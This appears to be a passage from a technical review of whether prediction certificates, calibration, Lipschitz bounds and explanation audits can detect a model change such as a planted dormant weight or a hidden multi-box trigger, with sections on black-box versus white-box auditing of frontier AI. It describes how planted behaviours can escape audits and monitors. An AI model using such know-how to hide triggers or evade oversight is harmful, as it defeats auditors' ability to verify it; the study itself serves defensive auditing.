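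An attribution method has "weak implementation invariance" if models that agree on every possible input get equal attributions, and "strong implementation invariance" if models need only agree on the data to get equal attributions. All removal-based methods have the weak property, and conditional removal also has the strong one. Researchers disagree about whether the strong property is desirable.

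### How close the predictions must be

Because δ is a maximum over the support, an average on a test set cannot establish it. In the lender's case, suppose one applicant in a hundred ticks the broker box, independently of everything else, and f′ gives the box a huge weight. The two models agree on 99 per cent of applicants, but their probabilities may differ by nearly 1 for the rest, which would make δ close to 1 and the bound useless.

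A more general inequality, Lemma 4, handles this case better. Let Q be the share of filled-in inputs that fall in a region where the models differ by at most δ, and let B cap the size of any output. Then

|f(x_S) − f′(x_S)| ≤ δ·Q + 2B·(1 − Q).

For an applicant who left the box empty, at least 99 per cent of the filled-in inputs also have an empty box, and the models agree exactly on those inputs. On the rest, their predicted probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the second term is at most 0.01. With three features, the models' conditional Shapley vectors for such an applicant are therefore at most 2√3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.035 apart, however large the planted weight is.

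The same inequality bounds the error caused by poor estimates of the conditional distribution. The theorems assume exact removal, but in practice researchers have to estimate how the features depend on one another. For a wine-quality dataset, Lin and colleagues trained a generative network to do this and drew 250 samples for each removal. If 5 per cent of such samples fall outside the support, two models with identical predictions can still differ by 0.05 in f(x_S).

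Having equal certificates is also a much weaker condition than making equal predictions. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the chance of repayment be 0.5 + 0.2·x₁ + 0.2·x₂. One model predicts 0.5 + 0.2·x₁ and another predicts 0.5 + 0.2·x₂. Both are right 70 per cent of the time and perfectly calibrated, and by symmetry they have the same conformal coverage. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, their conditional Shapley values are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) respectively. The theorem does not apply because the models give different answers for half of the applicants. Publishing only accuracy, calibration error and coverage therefore does not determine any of these explanations. Using the theorem requires comparing the two models' outputs case by case.

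### What Shapley values miss

Changing a model without changing its scores on the support leaves its conditional Shapley values the same. A dormant coordinate gets no credit, because knowing that it is zero adds no information, and every other feature keeps its value. Conditional values can therefore fail to show that a model is fragile. With the identical features above, the model 100·x₁ − 99·x₂ also has conditional values (1, 1) at (2, 2), but its interventional values are (200, −198). If a faulty sensor shifted x₂ alone by 0.1, the score would move by 9.9.

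Interventional values would expose that model, but they do not necessarily expose a dormant coordinate. For a linear score, the interventional Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j(x) = w_j · (x_j − mean of x_j),

a formula that Shakhovska and colleagues use in their supplement. If v is zero in the input and in all the reference data, its value is 8 × (0 − 0) = 0, whatever the planted weight of 8 would do in deployment. Interventional removal puts familiar values into unfamiliar combinations, but it cannot supply a value that a feature has never taken. A baseline with v = 1 would give −8 and reveal the weight.

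In their measurements, Shakhovska and colleagues use profiles of average absolute SHAP values, which estimate Shapley values, to compare five types of model on equal terms. On reference inputs from the certification distribution, such a profile would be identical for the two models in their theorem, but the models' gradient profiles differ. So the claim that explanation certificates detect the change holds only for some explanations and reference inputs.

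### Certified radii

Shakhovska and colleagues also say that certified robustness, generalisation bounds and PAC-Bayes are prediction-side guarantees "in the exact sense of Theorem 1". But the comparison with F showed that a planted weight shrinks the certified radius without changing any score on the support.

Their numerical example shows by how much. With the generating weights, |w| = 3.05, and the planted weight of 8 raises the length to √(9.33 + 64) = 8.56. A case with an absolute score of 3 has

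- radius 3 / 3.05 = 0.98 under f;
- radius 3 / 8.56 = 0.35 under f′.

A certifier who compared the radii would see the difference, but Shakhovska and colleagues reported none.

Randomised smoothing would also distinguish f from f′, without access to the weights. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 on every feature gives the score a standard deviation of |w|. The share of noisy copies that keep a positive label is N(3/|w|), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 84 per cent for f and 64 per cent for f′. Because both models are linear, the resulting radii are again 0.98 and 0.35, apart from sampling error.

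The result depends on letting v vary. A certifier who drops constant columns before testing, or who allows only perturbations that stay on the support, finds a radius of 0.98 for both models. Even a radius that covers every direction can fail to detect a change of explanation. The models x₁ and x₂ have weight vectors of length 1 and equal scores on the data, so their radii always agree. But their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, so F is zero. For a linear model with known scores, the radius determines the length of the gradient but not its direction.

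### Bounds that depend on the weights

Generalisation bounds do not all belong in the same class, because the test-set bound is the same for f and f′ but the norm-based bound differs. In the numerical example, the planted weight raises the spectral complexity Φ from 9.3 to 73.3 and makes the complexity term in the norm-based bound 2.8 times as large.

For PAC-Bayes the answer depends on the prior and the posterior. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, the posterior has the same shape but is centred on the model's weights, and both have variance 1 in every direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is |w|²/2, which is 4.7 for f and 36.7 for f′. In a standard version of the bound, the margin above the training error is

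√( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

With 1,000 training cases and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 0.077 for f and 0.148 for f′, so this certificate does change. The training error is the same for both because random variation in the weight on v is multiplied by zero.

The difference disappears if the modeller gives f and f′ equal prior weight as two entries on a finite list, because their bounds are then equal. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that, for most such bounds, the best posterior also reweights f and f′ equally. The guarantee then gives no reason to prefer f to f′. PAC-Bayes as a whole is therefore neither entirely prediction-side nor entirely structural.

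A bound that uses the weights is also a poor substitute for an explanation. The models x₁ and x₂ use different features but have the same Φ and the same divergence from a prior centred on zero. Adding a pair of hidden units that cancel each other out raises Φ without changing any gradient or Shapley value of the output. A change in the bound may be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify a feature.

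### Smooth models and stable explanations

Lipschitz constants tie predictions to a different property of explanations, their stability when the input changes. A model is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most L·t. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use a version that allows exceptions, requiring the inequality to hold for a share of at least 1 − α of the pairs of inputs no more than r apart. They define an explainer's "astuteness" as the share of such pairs whose explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs.

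For Shapley values that set removed features to zero, the theorem takes λ = 2√d·L under Euclidean distance. The reasoning is the same as for two similar models. Each term f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) can change by at most 2L times the distance, and combining the features multiplies this bound by √d. Leave-one-out methods have the same constant. RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep a given feature, has √d·L, but its proof allows no exceptions.

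The lender's probabilities have L = ¼. With two features, λ is 0.71, so applicants at distance 0.1 have Shapley vectors at most 0.071 apart. For the raw score, L = 1 and the theorem's bound on the rate is 2.83, but the actual maximum is 0.8, the larger of the two weights.

A model that is smooth on the data may not be smooth on the inputs that the explainer uses. For Shapley values, Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution also covers inputs with features set to zero. They state that leave-one-out needs no such assumption, but a small example suggests that it does. If two features are always equal, the model 100·(x₁ − x₂) returns 0 on all the data, so it satisfies the inequality there for any positive L. At (2, 2), removing one feature at a time gives the attributions (200, −200), and at (2.1, 2.1) it gives (210, −210). The explanation changes by 100 times as much as the input,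 whereas the theorem with L = 0.01 would allow at most 0.03 times as much.

This gap closes if the Lipschitz constant holds on all inputs, which Lin and colleagues assume when they prove their bound. For interventional removal, they get the same constant of 2√d·L. For conditional removal, they replace L with L + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the model's outputs and M measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For two standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives M = 1.54, so a model with L = ¼ and outputs up to 1 has an effective constant of 3.3. Conditional removal therefore gives worse guarantees than interventional removal when the input changes, although its guarantees are better when the model changes.

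Khan and colleagues measured astuteness for three explainers and four types of classifier on seven datasets. Observed astuteness always exceeded the predicted lower bound, by an average of between 0.003 and 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound that is off by 0.761 has little practical use. RISE has the smallest proven constant of the three explainers, but it was consistently the least astute in a direct comparison, so these bounds don't help in choosing an explainer. They do seem to predict the direction of change correctly, since a network's explanations became more stable when the researchers limited its Lipschitz constant during training.

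Lin and colleagues found a similar effect with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. On the wine data and on images of digits, stronger weight decay made Shapley values less sensitive to small changes in the input, while test accuracy hardly changed.

A model's smoothness does not determine which features it uses. The models x₁ and x₂ both have L = 1, and their explanations are perfectly smooth but contradict each other. Khan and colleagues warn that stability can conflict with correctness.

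### Calibration on the explainer's inputs

A model's calibration error on ordinary inputs does not limit how it behaves when an explainer blanks out half of its input. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) therefore study calibration on the altered inputs. The model's output is f_S when an explainer keeps the features in S and alters the rest. Their calibration error CE(f_S) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual label frequencies, given that output, and the model's predicted probabilities.

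Their first result concerns the importance of features for overall performance. Let v(S) be the reduction in average log loss from keeping S instead of altering everything. Then

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S ; Y) − CE(f_S).

The first term is the divergence between the overall frequencies of the labels and the model's output when every feature is altered. The second is the mutual information between the output and the label, which measures how much the output reveals about the label. Calibration error directly lowers the value of a set of features. If keeping S yields 0.20 units of information, the first term is zero and the calibration error is 0.26, then v(S) is −0.06, which makes informative features look harmful.

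For the explanation of a single prediction, let φ*(x) be the attributions that the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated under every alteration, and let CE_max be the largest calibration error over all sets S. Their Theorem 3.4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) · ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √( 8·ln(1/δ) ).

The last term makes this bound uninformative at usual confidence levels. With δ = 0.05, that term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side cannot exceed 4, and the bound guarantees nothing even with perfect calibration.

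An average version is much more useful, and it follows from a short argument for Shapley values. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in any one probability is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A Shapley value averages differences between two such probabilities, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares. Together these steps give

E[ (1/d) · ‖φ(X) − φ*(X)‖² ] ≤ 2·CE_max.

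This bounds the average over cases, and Markov's inequality then gives a bound of 2·CE_max/δ for at least a fraction 1 − δ of them.

Decker and colleagues measured large calibration errors on altered inputs. For four image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the largest error per model ranged from 0.037 to 0.418. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits by a constant chosen on unaltered data. For a vision transformer with blanked-out image regions, it raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306. Their method, ReCalX, chooses a separate constant for each level of alteration and lowered the error to 0.008. These figures pool sets of similar size, so they may understate CE_max. Taken at face value, they imply that ReCalX lowers the average bound from 0.52 to 0.016, which corresponds to a drop in typical error per attribution from 0.72 to 0.13.

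Explanations also became more stable under small changes to the image. For the same transformer, the average sensitivity of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered inputs, fell from 1.50 to 1.16. On a dataset of electricity prices, retraining the model without the three features ranked highest after ReCalX raised its loss by 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the top three in the original ranking. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), a shorter paper, reports closer agreement between explanations and the image regions that people consider important.

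None of this measures faithfulness to the original model. A badly calibrated model may really respond to a blank patch with unreasonably high confidence, and the uncorrected attributions correctly reflect that response, whereas the target φ* belongs to a corrected model. Retraining shows which features carry information about the label, and human agreement shows which regions people would use, but neither establishes what the original network used.

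Two models can have different explanations even if both are perfectly calibrated on altered inputs. In the earlier example with identical features, suppose the values are symmetric around 0 and the chance of repayment is σ(x₁), where σ is the logistic function. The models σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) are then both perfectly calibrated. If the explainer replaces a feature with 0, each model returns either its usual probability or the overall rate of one half, so both remain perfectly calibrated under every alteration. Yet at (2, 2), their Shapley values are (0.38, 0) and (0, 0.38). The theorem allows this because it ties each model's explanation only to a calibrated version of the same model.

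### Generalisation bounds for local explanations

A generalisation bound can use an explanation to limit a model's error, or it can limit the error of the explanation itself. Khan and colleagues cite work by Li, Nagarajan, Plumb and Talwalkar (2020) on connections between explainers and generalisation. The basic inequalities take only a few lines to prove.

Suppose a simple model g serves as an explanation of a complex model f. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so

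P( f(X) ≠ Y ) ≤ P( g(X) ≠ Y ) + P( f(X) ≠ g(X) ).

If the lender picks g from a million scorecards and g makes 72 errors on 1,000 applicants, the bound for a million candidates caps its error at 0.072 + 0.096 = 0.168, with 99 per cent confidence. A neural network that disagrees with g on at most 3 per cent of applicants then has an error of at most 0.198, however many weights it has. The lender can estimate the disagreement without labels.

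Guarantees are harder to prove for local explanations, which fit a different simple model around each input. A local model fitted at x can match f(x) perfectly and still predict f poorly at other inputs. A useful bound must therefore depend on how well the local models fitted at neighbouring inputs predict f at x, and it must limit how complicated those models can be. Such a bound is tighter when a good simple explanation exists, but that explanation may not be unique. If features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model that uses only x₁ can make exactly the same predictions as one that uses only x₂, so an explanation based on either feature can fit both models perfectly.

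The lender can bound the explanation's own error by applying the test-set formula with a different loss. It fixes an explainer in advance and scores each explanation from 0 to 1 by how badly it predicts the model's outputs near the input. If the average score on 1,000 fresh inputs is 0.05, the true average is at most 0.05 + 0.048 = 0.098 with 99 per cent confidence. This guarantees only average faithfulness, and only in the neighbourhoods that the lender tested. If v is zero in all of them, an explanation of f′ that omits v fits perfectly. If the neighbourhoods include noise in v with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same explanation has a root-mean-square error of 0.8 in predicting the model's score, because the planted weight is 8.

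The table sets out what each guarantee constrains.

| Guarantee | What it constrains in explanations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, calibration error, coverage or a test-set error bound, as single figures | None of the attributions considered here | Which features the model uses |
| Equal scores on the whole support | Conditional Shapley values, exactly | Interventional values, gradients off the data, circuits |
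| Scores within δ on the whole support | Conditional Shapley values, to within 2√d·δ | Gradients, even along the data |
| Equal outputs on all inputs | All removal-based attributions and output gradients | Gradients of single logits, circuits |
| Certified radius that covers all directions | For a linear model with known scores, the length of the gradient | The direction of the gradient |
| Norm-based bound, or PAC-Bayes centred on the weights | The overall size of the weights | Which features the weights favour |
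| Lipschitz constant on all inputs | Stability of removal-based attributions when the input changes | Agreement between models |
| Calibration on the explainer's altered inputs | Average distance from the calibrated model's attributions | Faithfulness to the original model, agreement between models |
| Test-set bound on explanation error | Average faithfulness in the tested neighbourhoods | Features that do not vary there |

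## What a test must observe to detect the change

No prediction-side certificate can detect the dormant coordinate in Theorem 1, because no certified input activates it. Shakhovska and colleagues argue in their Corollary 1.1 that an auditor needs the model's gradients to find it. However, an auditor could also find it by testing the model on chosen inputs, which matters when the model's internals are secret.

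### Corollary 1.1

Suppose an auditor must decide whether a model is f or f′. The size of a test is its probability of raising an alarm when the model is f, and its power is that probability when the model is f′. The first half of the corollary correctly states that power equals size for any test that uses only samples of input, label and output from the certification distribution. The samples have the same distribution under both models, so the test's result does too. A test that wrongly flags f 5 per cent of the time therefore flags f′ only 5 per cent of the time, however many samples it uses.

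The second half is that any test whose power exceeds its size "must evaluate the sensitivity map", which gives the model's gradient at each input. This does not follow, because the proof rules out only tests that use nothing except those samples. An auditor who can query the model can also make up an application, such as that of the earlier applicant with income 1 and credit record 0, whom both models refuse when the broker box is empty. Ticking the box changes the decision of f′ but not that of f, so this one query distinguishes the models even if the interface returns only decisions. If the interface returns probabilities, the auditor can convert them back into scores, and the change in score from ticking the box is the planted weight.

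Queries can recover the gradient as well. The logistic models in the preprint's numerical check have 13 features, including the column of zeros. One query with every feature at 0, and one more for each feature set to 1 on its own, give the intercept and all 13 weights, and therefore F. For a smooth model of any kind, an auditor can approximate the slope in feature i by

( s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x) ) / h,

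where eᵢ is a step of length 1 in that feature and h is small. The gradient of an output summarises the outputs near x. It is not a fact about the model's internals.

On a charitable reading of the corollary, any test that distinguishes f from f′ counts as evaluating the sensitivity map, because the models differ only in W and the test therefore gives some information about W. This reading includes black-box queries, so under it the corollary gives no reason to ask for the weights.

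Shakhovska and colleagues classify monitors as behavioural or structural, and write that the ones that escape the theorem are "precisely those that read the model's structure". But in the same passage they accept that a detector of adversarial inputs also escapes it if run during deployment, because the detector observes the deployment distribution P′, and such a detector need not read any structure. The auditor's made-up application is the same kind of input, submitted earlier. So whether a monitor escapes the theorem depends on whether it has information from off the support.

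Theorem 1 gives the explanation side information from outside the support but limits the prediction side to the support. The preprint's supplement defines the sensitivity profile as an average over a reference measure "charging every coordinate", so every feature, including v, must vary among the reference inputs. The prediction-side certificates use only inputs with v at zero. With the same reference inputs, they would also detect the change, since the accuracy of f′ fell by about half in the numerical check once v was active. Even a gradient at v = 0 contains off-support information, because the slope in v describes what the model would return if v were slightly above zero. The theorem therefore does not meet the requirement that both sides have equal information. It shows that predictions on the support are not enough, but not that explanations have an advantage over predictions on the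 same inputs.

### Changes that gradients miss

Reading gradients can also fail. Let f″ have the score

s(x) + W·max(0, v − ½).

For v below ½, the added term and its slope are both zero. On every certified input, f″ has the same output and gradient as f, and F is 1. But at v = 1, the added term raises the score by W/2. With W = 1.73, the score of the applicant above goes from −0.40 to 0.47, and f″ approves the loan. A neural network can compute the added term with a single hidden unit.

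| What the auditor observes | Added term W·v | Added term W·max(0, v − ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at v = 0 | No change | No change |
| Gradients at v = 0 | Slope of W in v | No change |
| Outputs at v = 1 | Score higher by W | Score higher by W/2 |
| Gradients at v = 1 | Slope of W in v | Slope of W in v |

Doubling W in the thresholded term gives 2W·max(0, v − ½). A box on a form is either empty or ticked, so v is 0 or 1, and at both values this term equals W·v. The two models then treat every possible applicant identically and do the same harm. Yet on certified inputs, with W = 1.73, F is 0.5 for one model and 1 for the other. This difference comes entirely from fractional values of v, which no form can produce.

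Varying every coordinate helps only if the variation is large enough. If an auditor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to v, the result exceeds ½ about once in 3.5 million draws, so a profile built from 1,000 reference inputs would almost certainly give v no weight. In a language-model experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues, an audit on clean inputs missed a planted trigger, and they do not claim that every explanation audit finds every dormant failure.

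### The cost of search

One query was enough because the auditor knew which box to tick. Suppose instead that the form has 20 boxes and the model reacts to a single pattern of ticks, which never occurs in the certification data. Let m(x) be the number of boxes that match the pattern, and add the term

W·max(0, m(x) − 19½)

to the score. A form with even one mismatch gets its ordinary score and its ordinary gradient, so nothing tells the auditor that the search is getting closer. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, and trying them in random order takes about 524,000 queries on average. Ten more boxes would multiply the work by about a thousand.

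The hidden unit that computes this term has a weight of +1 on each box ticked in the pattern and −1 on each box left empty, so anyone with access to the weights can read off the pattern. This avoids the million queries that would eventually have revealed the same thing. In a large network, a planted behaviour may depend on many units at once, which makes it much harder to read from the weights. Proofs under standard cryptographic assumptions show that some planted changes are computationally undetectable even to someone who has the weights.

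### Auditing explanations from sampled cases

Some auditors cannot choose their inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a regulator or a group of users who can only pool the decisions and explanations a company has given them. The company controls both the model and the explainer, so it could supply explanations that merely look good. The paper examines how many cases the auditors would need to detect this.

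They define a local explanation at x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a simple classifier meant to imitate the model f inside that region. For Anchors, a method that explains a decision by a rule, the region is a box and g_x always returns the same label. They interpret a gradient explanation as a small ball around x with a linear classifier. Three quantities then matter, given a data distribution μ:

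- the local loss at x, which is the share of cases in R_x on which g_x and f disagree;
- the explainability loss L_γ, which is the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ;
- the locality λ, which is the smallest probability, over all x in the support, that a new case falls in R_x.

The auditor gets n independent cases from μ, with the decision and the explanation for each, and must estimate L_γ. An estimate counts as accurate if it lies between L_{γ(1+ε₁)} − ε₂ and L_{γ(1−ε₁)} + ε₂, where ε₁ allows a small error in the threshold and ε₂ allows one in the share.

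The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor splits the cases into two parts and uses the second part to check the explanations in the first. Only cases that fall inside R_x say anything about g_x, so small regions need many cases. Up to logarithmic factors, the procedure succeeds with

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

cases. For the lower bound, let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. Under mild conditions on μ, with ε below 1/48 and γ below ⅓, every auditor has some classifier and some explainer of locality λ on which it fails at least a third of the time, unless it gets more than

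c₀ / ( ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

cases, for fixed constants c₀ and c₁. Both bounds therefore grow roughly as 1/λ. The difficult step was to exclude an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions. The proof uses a random family of classifiers for which a handful of cases in a region gives no information at all about which classifier the auditor faces.

The paper's high-dimensional example shows how small λ, the share of the data that an explanation's region covers, can get. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier is positive on the inner and outer spheres and negative on the middle one. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that consists of a ball and a linear classifier either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of the data, because a larger ball takes in too much curvature for a linear rule. With 20 features,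 that share is one case in 1.16 billion, so the auditor would need over a billion cases to expect even one more in the region. The proven minimum is far lower. With the constants in the proof and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound at this locality rules out a successful audit with about 84,000 cases or fewer.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can have regions large enough for an audit when the data are tabular and have few features. Shapley values do not fit the framework, because it is unclear what region they describe. They also stress that a low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. As with the test-set bound on explanation error, an explanation of f′ that leaves out v can have zero loss, however many cases the auditor collects.

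They conclude that auditors need more access to the model, perhaps to its full specification or its training data. Less access would be enough for this particular problem, which comes from having to wait for cases to land in R_x. An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to wait. If the auditor knows how cases are distributed inside the region and can generate them, about 740 queries are enough to estimate one local loss to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the value of λ.

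### What explanations add to an auditor's queries

An auditor who can choose inputs may also get an explanation with each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries these explanations save. It calls a property testable if the property is the same for any two models that give the same output on every input. Its main example is feature sensitivity. A feature is sensitive if there is a responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels. The paper proves that sensitivity is testable, so in principle an auditor can decide it without the weights. This result already covers f and f′ in Corollary 1.1, because f ignores v and the planted weight in f′ makes v sensitive. The gradient of a single logit is not testable in this sense, because it can change while every output stays the same.

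Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs. If a share ε of all pairs are responsive, then ln(1/δ)/ε random pairs include at least one responsive pair with probability 1 − δ or more. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 pairs. For one box in the 20-box pattern, a pair can be responsive only if the other 19 boxes match, which happens once in 524,288 pairs. With the same δ, the auditor then needs about 1.6 million pairs.

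Counterfactual explanations help most. A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the other label. For a linear classifier, the step from an input to its counterfactual is parallel to the weights, so a single query shows which features have a weight of zero. The lender's applicant at (2, 1) has the counterfactual (1.4, 0.2), and the difference between them, (0.6, 0.8), happens to equal the weights. Under f′, the same applicant with an empty box has the counterfactual (1.85, 0.80) with v = −0.43, and the change in v reveals the planted weight.

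This works only because Yadav and colleagues let the explainer search the whole input space, including impossible values of v. If it could return only past applicants, v would stay at zero and the auditor would learn nothing about it. The auditor also has to know that the model is linear. Under f″, the same applicant has the counterfactual (1.4, 0.2) with the box still empty, so an auditor who wrongly assumed linearity would conclude that the model does not depend on v.

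Other explanations save fewer queries in the worst case. The auditor may learn nothing from a truthful anchor beyond the label. Typical anchors were more useful, and on census income data the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model with lower error. For decision trees, the explanation is the path that an input takes through the tree. The worst-case number of queries grows with the number of nodes, but the averages were much smaller. On credit-default data, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries with path explanations and 905 with random testing. On the census data, a tree with 188 nodes took 11 queries with path explanations and 248 with random testing.

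All of this assumes that the provider answers honestly. If the provider answers every query from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect it. If the labels are true but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. Checking an anchor's claimed precision to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 samples, whereas 300 random pairs would probably find a feature that matters in 1 per cent of pairs. They therefore advise auditors who suspect a lie to ignore anchors and test random pairs. One query confirms a counterfactual's label, but showing that no closer input has that label can be computationally hard.

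### Closed interfaces and white-box audits

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude from Corollary 1.1 that certification before deployment against this family of failures is "not achievable under the theorem's information constraints" when outsiders cannot access gradients, weights or activations. Examples include commercial interfaces, closed foundation models and some regulated devices. They propose certifying models where structural access is available, for example through audits at the vendor or by depositing the weights with a third party.

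The claim depends mainly on its qualification about information constraints, which applies to an auditor who sees only cases from the certification distribution. An auditor with access to a closed interface is not limited in this way, because anyone who can send inputs to the lender's model can tick the broker box. If the auditor also knows that the model is logistic, a few queries determine it completely, and the certificate is as good as one based on the weights.

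A weaker version of the conclusion holds. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A model that has behaved normally on a million inputs may still behave abnormally on the next. Auditors of large neural networks can rarely make an assumption as strong as linearity.

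Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes the search far more effective. Gradients can guide an attack towards inputs on which the model fails, while many black-box attacks estimate the same gradients slowly from repeated queries. An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's activations directly or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Interpretability tools may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if no classifier can tell from a language model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than a list of harmless replies. Developers who know the black-box tests in advance can also adjust the model's outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

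I don't think these advantages apply equally to all failures, since the 20-box pattern provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based search. Casper and colleagues themselves describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. For circuits, though, the case for internal access is decisive, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

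*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*

A 2024 paper argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Repeated queries are easy to run, work for any kind of model, and yield evidence about how the particular system behaves in practice. This argument is compatible with the position that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. White-box access doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own computations on the model through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises.

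Evaluators of the most capable models had much less than this at the start of 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that external evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and usually had days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The paper proposes three levels of access: black-box with minimal information, grey-box with some internals such as log-probabilities, and white-box with comprehensive information.

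Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranked by how little the auditors take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, presumably including the substitution of a different model, which defeats the audits in *XAudit*.

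Unlike the auditor in Corollary 1.1, even black-box evaluators can choose their inputs, but their time is limited. At ten queries a second, trying every setting of 20 boxes takes about 29 hours, and trying every setting of 30 boxes would take more than three years.

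## Whether equal predictions should imply equal explanations

Suppose two models make the same predictions and a method gives them different explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that the predictions leave out something important about the models. One could instead blame the method for reporting a difference that affects no prediction. Which conclusion is right depends on which inputs the models agree on and what the explanation is for.

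### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives such networks the same attributions. The paper argues that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a definition that does not refer to how the network is built. In practice, a network with more weights than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and the random starting point of training may determine which one it reaches. Applicants should not get different explanations because training started from a different point.

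Two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail this requirement. They pass credit backwards through the network using ratios of finite changes instead of slopes, and such ratios do not obey the chain rule. Write r(z) for the larger of z and 0, and consider two small networks:

A(x) = r( r(x₁) − 1 − r(x₂) )

B(x) = r( r(x₁ − 1) − r(x₂) ).

Networks A and B return the same output for every input. Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1) raises that output from 0 to 1. In A, the outer unit's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so credit passes back at a ratio of ½ and the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In B, the ratio is 1 for the outer unit and ⅔ for the inner unit, so the attributions are (2, −1).

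Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. For each feature, this method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in that feature. Both networks are flat for the first half of the line and have slopes of 1 and −1 in the two features for the second half, so both get attributions of (1.5, −0.5).

Implementation invariance does not determine which explanation is correct. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Both methods are implementation invariant, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

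The axiom does not conflict with Theorem 1. The models f and f′ agree only while the broker box is empty, so they are not functionally equivalent, and a method may give them different gradients without breaking the axiom. Only Lin and colleagues' strong version of the axiom, which they call "perhaps reasonable", would forbid this. Adding the same function to every logit is a harder case, because it changes the logits but not the probabilities. If the probabilities count as the network's output, the altered network is functionally equivalent to the original, and the gradient of a single logit breaks the axiom. The axiom doesn't apply if the logits are the output, since the two networks then differ.

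*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) interprets the axiom as requiring attributions to ignore every aspect of the implementation. That requirement is sensible for a claim about input features but would be a mistake for a circuit, where the implementation is what is being explained. If two networks reach the same outputs by different steps, a single description of those steps is wrong about at least one of them.

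Even for input features, the axiom does not cover every change that leaves predictions the same. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) adds a requirement called input invariance. Suppose the lender starts recording income as its difference from the average, which is 1, and changes the constant in the score from −1 to −0.4 to compensate. Every applicant keeps the same score, and the weights stay the same. But multiplying the gradient by the input, a common attribution method, now gives the applicant with income 2 and credit record 1 attributions of (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1.2, 0.8). Changing how income is recorded has reversed the ranking of the two features. The axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues does not forbid this, because the two scores are different functions of the recorded numbers.

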